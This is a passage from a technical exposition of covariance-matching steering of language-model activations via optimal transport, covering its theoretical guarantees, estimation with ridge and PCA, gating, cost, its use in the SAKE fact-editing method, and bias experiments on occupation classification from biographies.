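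Since $W^{-1}$ is positive definite, the last term is never negative, and it vanishes only if $y=T(h)$. So no map, even a non-affine or randomised one, can give the source class the target's mean and covariance while moving activations less than $T$ does. This holds for class distributions of any shape, provided their variances are finite. Singh and colleagues state the result only for affine maps, while *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) states it in this general form.

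If both classes are Gaussian, $T$ turns the source distribution into exactly the target distribution, because an affine map sends a Gaussian to a Gaussian, and a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. By the identity, no coupling of the two distributions has a smaller mean squared distance. The same argument works for any elliptical family, meaning all the distributions that affine maps can produce from a single spherically symmetric one. Examples are Gaussians and uniform distributions on solid ellipsoids. If the activations of both classes belonged to the same elliptical family, no classifier of any depth could tell the steered source class from the target class. Activations cannot be exactly Gaussian, however, because, as Singh and colleagues note, the activations of texts form a discrete distribution, whereas a Gaussian is continuous.

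When the two classes do not belong to one elliptical family, $T$ generally produces a distribution that has the target's mean and covariance but is not the target distribution. $T$ still produces that distribution with the smallest possible mean squared distance between original and steered activations, because anything else with the same distribution has the same two moments and the identity applies to it. This is only a weak reason to choose $T$, since the mean shift is also the optimal transport from the source class to its own image. Many other maps share this property, because a theorem that Ansari and Rüschendorf cite establishes that a coupling is optimal if and only if it follows the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where there is a kink). An affine map $Wh+b$ with $W$ symmetric and no negative eigenvalues is the gradient of the convex function $\tfrac12h^\top Wh+b^\top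 h$, so rescaling each coordinate by a positive factor is also optimal in this sense.

The identity also shows how far the steered source class remains from the target class. If $y$ now follows the actual target distribution and the coupling minimizes the last term, that term becomes the squared transport distance, weighted by $W^{-1}$, between the two. The squared transport distance from the original source class to the target class is therefore the sum of a part due to the means, a part due to the covariances and a part due to all other differences. Covariance matching removes the differences in mean and covariance but leaves the rest. Because the third part cannot be negative, the Gaussian formula, which gives the sum of the first two, is a lower bound on the squared transport distance between any two distributions with these means and covariances.

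Hamm and Korzeniowski trace the history of the bound in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023). Dowson and Landau proved it for arbitrary random vectors in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* (1982) and gave the linear relation that attains it. The early proofs that Gaussians attain the bound rest essentially on an optimisation result that Olkin and Pukelsheim published, also in 1982. Gelbrich proved a similar bound in 1990 and extended the case of equality to elliptical families, and many authors now use the name "Gelbrich bound". Singh and colleagues credit the Gaussian map to Knott and Smith's *On the optimal mapping of distributions* (1984).

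### Classes that share two moments and little else

A one-dimensional example shows how much the last term can hide. Suppose the source is a standard normal variable and the target is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so $T$ is the identity and the lower bound is zero. But the optimal transport map sends negative values to −1 and positive values to +1, at an average squared distance of $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.40$.

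The two classes are easy to tell apart. A classifier that assigns a point to the target class whenever $|x|$ is within 0.05 of 1 correctly classifies every target point and misclassifies only about 5 per cent of source points.

Smooth distributions with a single peak can have the same problem as this peculiar target. One example is a Gaussian and a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, both in 100 dimensions with mean zero and identity covariance. Covariance matching again does nothing. Figures from Ansari and Rüschendorf imply that turning the Gaussian into the t distribution takes an average squared movement of about 34.8, compared with a total variance of 100 for each class. Correcting the tails is also harder than correcting the covariance, because nobody has a general formula for the best map between two elliptical distributions with different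 tails, even when their covariances are equal.

Clusters cause a different kind of failure. Recall the four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with each class in two opposite quadrants. Put the centres at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and let each coordinate scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. The source class is long in the direction in which the target class is short, so the map presses the source clusters together until their centres are only 0.2 apart and stretches the scatter within each cluster about fourteenfold along the target's long direction. The clusters become two thin parallel streaks, densest in the middle, where the target class has no points. The covariances now agree exactly, but the difference between the two source clusters, which may have carried meaning, has nearly disappeared, and scatter that may have been noise now dominates. Whether real activations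 form clusters is an empirical question. Abdullaev and colleagues think they often do and model each class as a mixture of Gaussians.

### When a covariance has no inverse

As the scatter in that example shrinks, the map has to stretch it more. At zero scatter there is nothing to stretch, and $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ does not exist. An affine map cannot increase the number of independent directions in which the source class varies, so an exact match is impossible if $\Sigma_t$ has a higher rank than $\Sigma_s$.

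One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_s$ only within the directions in which the source activations vary. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) explains that, for Gaussians, the optimal linear map reaches the target's projection onto those directions, which is the whole target only if the target varies in no others. If the source in the two-dimensional example had variances of 4 and 0, the formula would give $W=\operatorname{diag}(0.707,0)$, and the steered class would have variances of 2 and 0 instead of the target's 2 and 2.

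*Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives the same condition, that the target must not vary where the source does not, but is too strict in describing it as necessary for an optimal map to exist. For example, if the source varies only along the horizontal axis and the map sends $(x,0)$ to $(x,x)$, the target varies along the diagonal, so the condition fails. But the map is optimal by the convexity criterion, because it has the symmetric matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose eigenvalues are 0 and 2. *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (2025) replaces the condition with an inequality between dimensions, which implies that an optimal map always exists in at least one direction, from source to target or from target to source.

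For steering, the pseudo-inverse causes most trouble when texts are scarce. With 300 texts per class and $D=768$, each sample covariance has rank at most 299. The source and target samples will typically vary in subspaces that share no direction, so the formula matches only the target's projection onto the source's subspace. The matrix $W$ also sends to zero any component of $h-\mu_s$ outside that subspace, so a new activation loses its differences from the source mean in the other 469 dimensions. Adding $I-P$ to $W$, where $P$ is the projection onto the source's subspace, keeps those components and changes nothing for the source texts in the sample.

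### Quadratic predictors

With full-rank covariances and classes of any shape, what does the second constraint guarantee? Consider a predictor that may use squares and products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves:

$$q(h)=a+u^\top h+h^\top Mh.$$

The average of a quadratic function $q(x)=a+u^\top x+x^\top Mx$ over a class is $a+u^\top\mu+\mu^\top M\mu+\operatorname{tr}(M\Sigma)$, which depends only on that class's mean and covariance. Once the two classes have the same mean and covariance, every such $q$ has the same average in both. It is then uncorrelated with the class label, so under squared loss it cannot predict the label better than the best constant guess.

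The result extends to every convex loss, including cross-entropy. To show this, we can put the activation's coordinates and their pairwise products into one long vector and apply the theorem on linear guardedness. Linear predictors on this vector are quadratic predictors on the activation, and the vector's class means agree exactly when the activation's class means and covariances do. So matching means and covariances prevents any quadratic predictor of the class from beating a constant one, as matching means does for linear predictors.

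This can matter a lot in high dimensions. Take two round Gaussian classes with $D=768$, a common mean, and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 in every direction. The classes are linearly guarded, but the squared distance from the common mean averages 768 in one and about 929 in the other, with little variation around those averages. A threshold between them classifies about 97 per cent of activations correctly. The difference would be hard to detect in any single coordinate, and the mean shift leaves it unchanged.

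As in the linear case, the guarantee holds only for convex loss. In the example with the target at −1 and +1, no quadratic predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, but thresholding $x^2$ just below 1 gives the right class about 84 per cent of the time when the classes are equally large. Predictors that use higher powers of $x$ would improve on that accuracy, and matching two moments does not restrict what they can detect.

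### Expected bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues offer a further guarantee, motivated by a finding of Gonen and Goldberg (2019) about word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. After a linear method had removed gender from the embeddings, words with the same gender association still clustered together. Singh and colleagues define the *expected bias by neighbours* as

$$\mathcal{B}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h_s-h_s'\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert h_s-h_t\rVert^2\,\Big|,$$

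where $h_s$ and $h_s'$ are independent draws from the source class and $h_t$ is an independent draw from the target class. They prove that covariance matching makes it zero for any distribution.

The proof is short. Two independent draws from one class differ by a vector with mean zero and covariance $2\Sigma_s$, so their average squared distance is $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s$. Draws from different classes are on average a squared distance of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ apart. Hence

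$$\mathcal{B}=\big|\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s-\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t-\lVert\delta\rVert^2\big|.$$

After covariance matching, the steered class has the target's mean and covariance, so everything cancels.

Only the traces enter this formula, though, and a trace is a single number. After mean matching the bias is $|\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s-\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t|$. To remove it we need only multiply all deviations from the mean by $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s}$, which is far less than matching a whole covariance matrix. In the two-dimensional example the factor is about 0.894:

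| Map | Expected bias by neighbours | Predictors that cannot beat a constant | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | None | 0 |
| Mean shift | 1 | Linear | 9 |
| Mean shift with one rescaling | 0 | Linear, plus any multiple of $\lVert h\rVert^2$ | 9.056 |
| Covariance matching | 0 | Quadratic | 9.771 |

The rescaling adds only 0.056 to the transport cost of the shift. It would also match the two round Gaussians in 768 dimensions, since their covariances differ only in scale. A full covariance matrix is worth using only if the classes' ellipsoids differ in shape or tilt and that difference matters downstream.

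Matching the means can increase $\mathcal{B}$, which makes it an awkward measure of clustering. Suppose the variances are the same as in the example, but the target mean is one unit from the source mean instead of three. Then $\mathcal{B}=|5-4-1|=0$ before any steering, because the wide spread of the source class offsets the distance between the means. Mean matching brings the classes together but raises the bias to 1.

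An expected bias of zero also doesn't show which activations are close together. With the normal source and the target at −1 and +1, the expected bias is zero, yet the nearest neighbours of every target point are other target points at exactly the same position. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns an average over the whole distribution and that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias, so they also count the genders among each biography's nearest neighbours.

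### What the later layers can still detect

The layers after the edit are neither linear nor quadratic. A Taylor expansion indicates what two matched moments can do for them. Let $f(h)$ be some number that the later layers compute from the activation, such as the score of a particular next word. If $f$ is smooth enough, its average over a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(h)]=f(\mu)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2f(\mu)\,\Sigma\big)+\text{terms in the third and higher moments}.$$

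The mean shift makes the first term equal for both classes, and covariance matching makes the second term equal. Belrose and colleagues apply this expansion to a network's loss on its inputs. They argue that the low-order terms should dominate at the start of training, and that the higher-order terms matter more as the network adapts to the data.

They tested this by applying the same transport formula to the pixels of images. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they computed the mean and covariance of each class and the 90 maps that carry one class's statistics to another's. They then gave the edited images to networks at various stages of training on ordinary images, and counted how often each network assigned an edited image to the target class. Random guessing would do so 10 per cent of the time, and a network that ignored the edit would do so far less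 often. Early in training, every network's rate rose well above 10 per cent. ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, peaked at over 40 per cent after about a thousand training steps. By the end of training (about 65,000 steps), the rate had often fallen below 10 per cent. So matching a class's mean and covariance can be enough to make a network assign an image to that class early in training, but often isn't enough later.

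Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, had found the same order of learning with a different design, including in networks pretrained on a larger image collection. Their networks first classified inputs by statistics such as the mean and covariance, and used higher-order statistics only later.

Belrose and colleagues prove that if two classes of text have the same token frequencies at each position, and the same frequencies of token pairs at each pair of positions, then the input embeddings of their token sequences have the same mean and covariance. Nonsense text could match prose in these frequencies, and a trained language model would still easily tell them apart.

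The image experiments suggest that matching covariances has limited effect in a fully trained model, but they concern raw inputs, which still have to pass through the entire network. In their toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues instead edit the last hidden state, from which the model computes its next-token scores almost directly. Matching the mean and covariance should work better there than at an early layer, because fewer non-linear steps remain that could respond to differences in higher moments.

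## Fitting the map and applying it during generation

The formula for $W$ uses two means and two covariances, which we have to estimate from texts. While the model runs, we also have to decide which activations belong to the source class. Errors in either step can prevent the exact match that holds in theory.

The whole procedure is short. In this pseudocode, each row of a matrix holds one activation:

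```
# S, T: source and target activations used for fitting
m_s, m_t = mean(S), mean(T)
C_s = cov(S) + ridge * I
C_t = cov(T) + ridge * I
R   = sqrtm(C_s)
W   = inv(R) @ sqrtm(R @ C_t @ R) @ inv(R)
b   = m_t - W @ m_s

def steer(h):
    if norm(h - m_s) < norm(h - m_t):    # the gate
        return W @ h + b
    return h

# check on activations that played no part in the fit
Y = S_new @ W + b
compare mean(Y), cov(Y) with mean(T_new), cov(T_new)
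```

Singh and colleagues computed their map with Python Optimal Transport, an open-source library. The call is `A, b = ot.gaussian.empirical_bures_wasserstein_mapping(S, T, reg=1e-6)`, and `S @ A + b` then gives the steered activations. *Source code for ot.gaussian*, by Gnassounou and Flamary, follows the same steps as the pseudocode, including adding a small constant (the ridge) to the diagonal of both covariances.

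### Texts, layer and token

The source and target texts should differ in the concept and as little else as possible, because the map copies every difference in mean and covariance, including those due to topic. It also helps to set aside some texts of each class at the start for the tests described below.

The next choice is which activation represents a text. For biographies, Singh and colleagues used the last layer, taking the activation of a special token that stands for the whole text in BERT and of the last token in GPT-2 and Llama 2. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), which studied gender in the same biographies, averaged over all the tokens instead. Either choice is fine for classification, because the classifier receives the same kind of vector that the map was fitted to.

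Fitting the map is harder for generation. To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues fitted it to the last token of complete sentences from online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. They then applied it at every step of generation, usually in the middle of a sentence. They suggest this mismatch may be one reason their method fell short of the best detoxification methods. Collecting activations at every position would remove the mismatch, but the labels would be noisier because most tokens in a toxic comment are harmless. Tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than one token from each of a thousand texts.

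Each edit changes the mean and covariance of activations at later layers, so anyone editing several layers should fit the maps in layer order, with the earlier edits applied.

### How many texts the covariance needs

Fitting the map requires a mean and a covariance for each of the two classes. At $D=4{,}096$, the width of Llama 2-7b, each mean has 4,096 entries and each covariance has 8,390,656 distinct entries. Reducing the activations to 768 dimensions lowers the covariance count to 295,296.

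With $D$ or fewer source texts the sample covariance has no inverse, and even with well over $D$ texts it can be a poor estimate. Suppose the true source covariance is the identity, $D=768$, and we have 1,000 texts. By a standard result on random matrices, the variances along the sample's principal axes will range from about 0.015 to 3.5, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. If the target variance is also 1, the map stretches the axis with the smallest sample variance about eightfold. This gives the sample texts the right variance along that axis, but new texts already have a variance of 1 there, so the map makes their ordinary variation eight times too large.

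Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, prove a bound on the error. Let $T$ be the map computed from the true moments and $\hat T$ the map computed from $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target samples, and let $n$ be the smaller of the two numbers. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}-1/n_s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat T(h)-T(h)\rVert\;\le\;C_0\sqrt{r(\Sigma_s)}\;\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r(\Sigma_s)}{n_s}},\ \sqrt{\frac{r(\Sigma_t)}{n_t}},\ \sqrt{\frac{t}{n}},\ \frac{t}{n}\right).$$

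Here $r(\Sigma)$ is the effective rank, the trace of $\Sigma$ divided by its largest eigenvalue. It equals $D$ when the variance is the same in every direction and is close to 1 when a single direction has nearly all the variance. The theorem assumes that both distributions have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that all eigenvalues of both covariances lie between two fixed positive constants. It also assumes that $n_t$ is at least some multiple of $r(\Sigma_t)$ and that $n_s$ is at least $D$ (strictly $D+1$, since estimating the mean uses up one sample).

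The error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many texts. Flamary and colleagues call this rate dimension-free, whereas the exponent for general transport maps gets worse as $D$ grows. But the bound still grows in proportion to $D$ if all eigenvalues lie between $c$ and $C$, because the effective rank is then at least $Dc/C$.

The theorem leaves the constant $C_0$ unspecified, but we can work out a simple case. If both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, the correct $W$ is the identity, and the fitted one differs from it by roughly half the difference between the sampling errors of the two covariance estimates. The root-mean-square error of a steered activation is then about $D/\sqrt{2n}$, with $n$ texts per class. For $D=768$ and 10,000 texts per class this is 5.4, about a fifth of the typical distance of an activation from its class mean (27.7).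 The corresponding error of the mean shift is 0.39. Reducing the error of the full map to a tenth of that distance requires about $50D$ texts per class, which is 38,400 at 768 dimensions and 204,800 at 4,096. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

Flamary and colleagues also ran an experiment of nearly this size. They took 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, blurred half of them, and estimated the map from sharp to blurred. The estimate was poor when they had fewer images than pixels, and improved at the predicted rate only from about 1,000 images. When they restricted the map to convolutions, which have far fewer free parameters, it improved at that rate from about ten images. The restriction suited this problem because a blur is a convolution, but nobody knows of an equally good restriction for activations.

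### Ridge, shrinkage and PCA

A ridge $\varepsilon$ replaces $\Sigma_s$ by $\Sigma_s+\varepsilon I$ and $\Sigma_t$ by $\Sigma_t+\varepsilon I$. The fitted map then matches the altered covariances exactly and the original ones approximately:

$$W\Sigma_sW=\Sigma_t+\varepsilon(I-W^2).$$

Along an axis that $W$ stretches by a factor $k$, the steered variance falls short of the target by $\varepsilon(k^2-1)$. This shortfall is negligible with enough data and a small ridge $\varepsilon$.

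With too little data, the ridge determines much of the map. If the source sample does not vary along some direction, the target sample has variance $v$ along it, and the direction is a principal axis of both, then the map stretches it by $\sqrt{1+v/\varepsilon}$, which is very large when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $v$. Published values of $\varepsilon$ differ by orders of magnitude. Singh's master's thesis lists $10^{-5}$ for the bias experiments and $10^{-7}$ for detoxification, and Avitan and colleagues also used $10^{-5}$. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which fits the same map to very few texts, uses 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama 2-7b.

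| Ridge | Used by | Stretch of a direction with source variance 0 and target variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | Singh, detoxification | 3,162 |
| $10^{-6}$ | Library default | 1,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | Singh, bias; Avitan and colleagues | 316 |
| 0.01 | Scialanga and colleagues, GPT2-XL | 10 |
| 0.5 | Scialanga and colleagues, Llama 2-7b | 1.7 |

The ridge values are not directly comparable, because a ridge has the units of a variance and activation sizes differ between models. Setting the ridge to a fraction of the average variance, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/D$, transfers better from one model to another. The small values are harmless if there are far more texts than dimensions, as in a large collection of biographies.

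A very small ridge may not produce a usable matrix. The library's test suite, in Debian's *test_gaussian.py*, includes a case with 766 source and 295 target samples in 800 dimensions and a ridge of $10^{-8}$. The expected result is a warning and a map with non-finite entries, presumably because rounding makes some eigenvalues slightly negative. In the warning message, Gnassounou and Flamary recommend a larger ridge. A larger ridge will remove the warning, but a map with finite entries can still stretch some directions a thousandfold, so the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is worth checking too.

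Shrinkage is similar to adding a ridge, but it replaces each sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with $(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha I$, so the total variance need not grow. Flamary and colleagues used $\alpha=10^{-6}$ on their images. In both methods, strong regularisation makes the two covariances nearly equal, and $W$ approaches the identity. Increasing the ridge therefore moves the map from full covariance matching towards a plain mean shift, and we can choose its size by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best match on new texts. This works only if both covariances receive the same ridge, because a large ridge on the source alone would shrink $W$ towards zero and send every activation to the target mean.

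Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the dimension instead. It keeps the $k$ directions in which the pooled activations vary most. Singh and colleagues reduced their Llama 2 activations from 4,096 to 768 dimensions in this way and trained the occupation classifier on the result. During generation we can't throw the other 3,328 dimensions away, because the model needs them to predict the next word. One solution is to apply the mean shift in all dimensions and the covariance correction only within the subspace:

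$$h\mapsto h+\delta+U(W_k-I)U^\top(h-\mu_s),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the $k$ principal directions and $W_k$ is the $k\times k$ map fitted within them. The drawback is that PCA ranks directions by variance, and the classes may differ most in shape along directions where neither varies much.

### A test before fitting the matrix

Sampling noise makes any two sample covariances differ, even if both samples come from the same class. So a positive Bures distance between the source and target samples is no evidence that their true covariances differ unless we compare it with a baseline.

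Take texts that will play no part in the fit and split each class at random into two halves, all four of the same size. Then compute three quantities:

1. the squared Bures distance between a source half and a target half;
2. the squared Bures distance between the two halves of one class, averaged over both classes;
3. the squared distance between the class means, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

The distance functions in PythonOT's *ot.gaussian* module return the distance itself, so we have to square it first.

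If the between-class figure is about the same as the within-class baseline, we have no evidence that the covariances differ, and a full matrix would fit only noise. If it is larger, a full matrix helps only when the real difference exceeds the noise that fitting adds. Errors in both sample covariances go into $W$. When the covariances are nearly equal and we fit on as many texts as each half contains, these errors leave a mismatch about equal to the baseline. The plain shift leaves the real difference, which is the between-class figure minus the baseline. The full matrix therefore leaves less mismatch than the shift when the between-class figure is more than twice the baseline. If we fit on $m$ times as many texts, this threshold drops to $1+1/m$ times the baseline. The rule is a first-order approximation for a map without much regularisation, and it fails when the halves have fewer texts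 than the activations have dimensions.

The third quantity indicates how much the choice between covariance matching and the mean shift could matter. The mean squared distance between an activation's images under the two maps is exactly $d_B^2(\Sigma_s,\Sigma_t)$. If the Bures term, after we subtract the baseline, is a tiny fraction of the mean term, the two methods send activations to almost the same places. They could still produce different text if the later layers are very sensitive to the small difference, but we would need evidence of this to justify using the matrix.

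The two round Gaussians from the previous section have 768 dimensions and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, so the true squared Bures distance between them is 7.68. With 10,000 texts in each half, the measured distance between the classes would be about 40 and the baseline about 33. By this test, we should not fit a full matrix on 10,000 texts per class. Yet the two classes are easy to tell apart, and a single scale factor, which we can estimate very accurately from 10,000 texts, corrects the difference. So a negative result rules out only the full matrix at that sample size, and we should still compare the traces of the two covariances.

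### Checking the fitted map

On the texts used for fitting, the match is exact apart from the ridge, so checking it there can only expose programming errors. A more useful check is to steer held-out source texts and compare their mean and covariance with those of held-out target texts. Comparing the two halves of the target class again shows how close a good match should be. If the true covariances are equal and the held-out set is as large as the fitting set, an unregularised map leaves roughly twice the squared Bures distance that the mean shift would, a difference that is easy to see.

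For generation, the new activations should come from the positions where the map will act, such as the middles of sentences. A map fitted to final tokens can pass a check on other final tokens and still be far off in the middle of a sentence. It is also best to run the check twice, once on all the source activations to test $W$ and $b$, and once with the gate on, because the gate changes the result.

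### Deciding which activations to steer

The derivation assumes that we know the class of every activation and leave the target class unchanged. Without a gate, the map also moves activations that are already where we want them. In the two-dimensional example, applying $W$ and $b$ to the target class raises the variance of its second coordinate from 2 to about 4.29 and moves its mean from $(3,0)$ to about $(5.09,0.73)$. An ungated mean shift would move the mean further, to $(6,0)$, but would preserve the covariance. The map changes the target's covariance because it was fitted to correct the source's. Singh and colleagues found that ungated covariance matching damages ordinary text much more than an ungated mean shift does.

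For biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict gender from the activation. It was right for 96.8 per cent of the development set, so about one biography in thirty was treated as the wrong gender. For generation, they used a simpler rule, applying the map only if the activation was closer to the source mean than to the target mean. They report that this worked better than classifiers. They don't explain why, but a classifier trained on the ends of sentences may well be unreliable mid-sentence.

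The nearer-mean rule is itself a linear classifier. Expanding the two squared distances shows that it steers an activation exactly when

$$\delta^\top\Big(h-\frac{\mu_s+\mu_t}{2}\Big)<0,$$

which in the example means a first coordinate below 1.5. If both classes are Gaussian, the gate catches 77 per cent of the source activations and wrongly steers 14 per cent of the target ones. The source activations that it misses stay where they are, and so the steered class no longer has the target's moments. Its mean is about $(2.50,-0.15)$ instead of $(3,0)$, and the variance of its first coordinate is about 1.10 instead of 2. Since even the means differ, linear guardedness fails too.

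That isn't necessarily bad for detoxification, because the activations that the gate misses already lie on the target's side and may not need to move. But the guarantees from the previous section, including zero expected bias by neighbours, hold for a perfect gate and only approximately for a real one. The gate also introduces a jump. In the example, the activation $(1.49,0)$ moves to about $(4.04,0.36)$, while the nearby activation $(1.51,0)$ doesn't move.

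### Partial strength

The usual way to weaken or strengthen a mean shift is to multiply $\delta$ by a factor. For the full map, we can move each activation a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its image:

$$h_\lambda=(1-\lambda)h+\lambda(Wh+b)=\big[(1-\lambda)I+\lambda W\big]h+\lambda b.$$

This is again an affine map with a symmetric positive definite matrix, so for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 it is the optimal transport map from the source to the distribution it produces. The squared movement is $\lambda^2$ times that of the full map. At $\lambda=\frac12$ in the example, the mean is $(1.5,0)$ and the variances are about 2.89 and 1.41, slightly less than the averages of the source and target variances (3 and 1.5).

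Values above 1 are risky. The map in the example scales one axis by 0.61, and at $\lambda=2$ that factor has dropped to 0.22. Beyond about 2.6 it is negative, and the map turns the cloud over along that axis. Avitan and colleagues therefore made a sensible choice when they wanted a stronger effect. Their variant, MiMiC+, applies the full map once and then adds twice the difference in means, so that the source mean travels three times the distance to the target mean while the covariance still matches. (Their printed formula has the difference the wrong way round, which would push activations back past the source mean. The rewritten biographies change gender in the intended direction, so this must be a misprint.)

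It can be useful to give the two corrections separate strengths, $\alpha$ for the mean and $\lambda$ for the covariance:

$$h\mapsto\mu_s+\alpha\delta+\big[(1-\lambda)I+\lambda W\big](h-\mu_s).$$

An experiment that holds $\alpha$ at 1 and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 would isolate what the covariance contributes, because the only change is from mean matching to covariance matching.

### Computing cost

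According to Flamary and colleagues, fitting the map takes on the order of $(n_s+n_t)D^2+D^3$ operations. With 100,000 texts per class and $D=4{,}096$, the first term is about $3.4\times10^{12}$ and the second about $7\times10^{10}$. Running a model with seven billion parameters over the same texts takes thousands of times as much computation, so fitting the map adds little to the total.

Applying the map takes $D^2$ multiplications per token, or 16.8 million at $D=4{,}096$, while a shift takes 4,096 additions. A model with seven billion parameters performs roughly seven billion multiplications per token, so the map adds about 0.25% to that total for each edited layer. The matrix takes up 34 megabytes at two bytes per number.

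We can apply an ungated map at the last hidden state with no extra computation by building it into the weights. The model computes its next-token scores from this state as $Eh$, where $E$ is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Since $E(Wh+b)=(EW)h+Eb$, we can replace $E$ by $EW$ and add the constant vector $Eb$ to the scores. GPT-2 also uses $E$ to read its input tokens, so we have to keep an unmodified copy for that. In the middle of a network, we generally can't build $W$ into the weights, because the next layer first normalises the activation, which is a non-linear step. We can still add a constant shift to the bias of the layer below. A gated map can't be built into the weights, because whether it acts depends on $h$.

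### Editing single facts with the same map

Scialanga and colleagues use covariance matching in their method, SAKE, to change a single fact that a model has learned, such as who holds an office. The source class contains activations that lead to the old answer, and the target class contains activations that lead to the new one. The map acts on the last token's final hidden state.

No labelled dataset exists for such a pair of classes, so they generate one. They ask a language model such as GPT-4 for 100 paraphrases of a sentence that breaks off just before the answer. They get source activations by running the original model on each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after an instruction to repeat the sentence with the old answer. They get target activations by running it on each paraphrase after an instruction to repeat the sentence with the new answer and not to mention the old one.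 Because both classes use the same sentences, differences of topic largely cancel. Some difference in wording remains, since every target prompt contains an instruction and only some of the source prompts do.

This gives at most 200 source activations and 100 target activations, in 1,600 dimensions for GPT2-XL and 4,096 for Llama 2-7b. Together, the deviations from the two class means span at most 298 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, both covariances consist of the ridge alone, so $W$ is exactly the identity. The fitted map is therefore a mean shift with a correction in a small subspace, where the ridge has a large influence. Storing a full matrix for each of 2,000 edits to Llama 2-7b would take 33.6 billion numbers, several times the model's parameter count, while storing only the correction takes about a thirteenth as many.

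The gate measures the distance between an embedding of the prompt and the centre of the source class, and applies the map if that distance is below a threshold (6.75 on Counterfact, a standard set of fact edits). A larger threshold includes more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts. This gate does not steer prompts that resemble neither class, whereas the nearer-mean gate steers any text on the source's side of the boundary, however far away it is.

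Scialanga and colleagues compared their map with a mean shift, using the same gate for both, over 2,000 edits from Counterfact. The figures are percentages of prompts for which the edited model gave the new answer:

| Model | Prompts | Mean shift | Covariance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Original wording | 85.05 | 97.00 |
| GPT2-XL | Paraphrases | 35.45 | 84.85 |
| Llama 2-7b | Original wording | 91.05 | 97.70 |
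| Llama 2-7b | Paraphrases | 40.73 | 82.03 |

The gain on paraphrases is very large, plausibly because the target activations vary less than the source ones, since an instruction has just fixed the answer. Covariance matching would then draw the paraphrases together around the target mean, while the shift would leave them scattered. Scialanga and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also ran the shift only at full strength, so a stronger shift might have closed part of the gap.

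A second dataset covers the consequences of an edit, where the right answer often differs from the new answer. For example, an edit that changes the president should also change the answer to a question about the president's son. On such two-step questions, covariance matching raised the score of Llama 2-7b from 20.79 to 44.32 per cent, but that of GPT2-XL only from 47.85 to 50.00. The fit for both models included generated examples of these consequences, about 50 per edit for Llama 2-7b and 10 for GPT2-XL, whose examples were multiplied by adding random noise. The smaller set may partly explain the smaller gain, though the two models also differ in size and in the ridge.

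## Evidence on bias: occupations, dialect and rewritten biographies

Singh and colleagues tested both maps on two classification tasks in which the classifier should work equally well for two groups of people. Covariance matching reduces bias much more than mean matching in predicting occupations from biographies, but it does not improve on mean matching in predicting the sentiment of tweets in two dialects.

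### The TPR gap

Both experiments measure bias by the gap in true positive rates, or TPR gap. The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its real members whom the classifier recognises. We compute it separately for men and women and subtract:

$$\text{gap}(y)=P(\hat y=y\mid y,\text{men})-P(\hat y=y\mid y,\text{women}),\qquad \text{TPR}_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{y}\text{gap}(y)^2}.$$

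Here $y$ is the true profession, $\hat y$ the predicted one and $K$ the number of professions. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of male surgeons and 60 per cent of female surgeons, 70 per cent of male nurses and 80 per cent of female nurses, and 75 per cent of teachers of either gender. The male-minus-female gaps are 0.20 for surgeons, −0.10 for nurses and 0 for teachers, and their root mean square is about 0.13.

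The measure doesn't penalise a classifier for predicting "surgeon" more often for men if more of the men are surgeons. It can fall because the classifier gets worse on the favoured group, so we also need to look at accuracy. Chance also keeps it above zero in practice. If a profession has 50 men and 50 women in the test data and the classifier recognises 80 per cent of each in the long run, the typical gap is 0.08. Every profession has the same weight, so a few professions with few people in the test data can raise the total noticeably.

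### Predicting occupations from biographies

The Bios dataset, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, consists of short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues mapped the activations of men's biographies to those of women's, using a small neural network as the gate. They then trained a logistic regression on the resulting activations to predict the profession. The direction of the mapping seemed to matter little in preliminary experiments.

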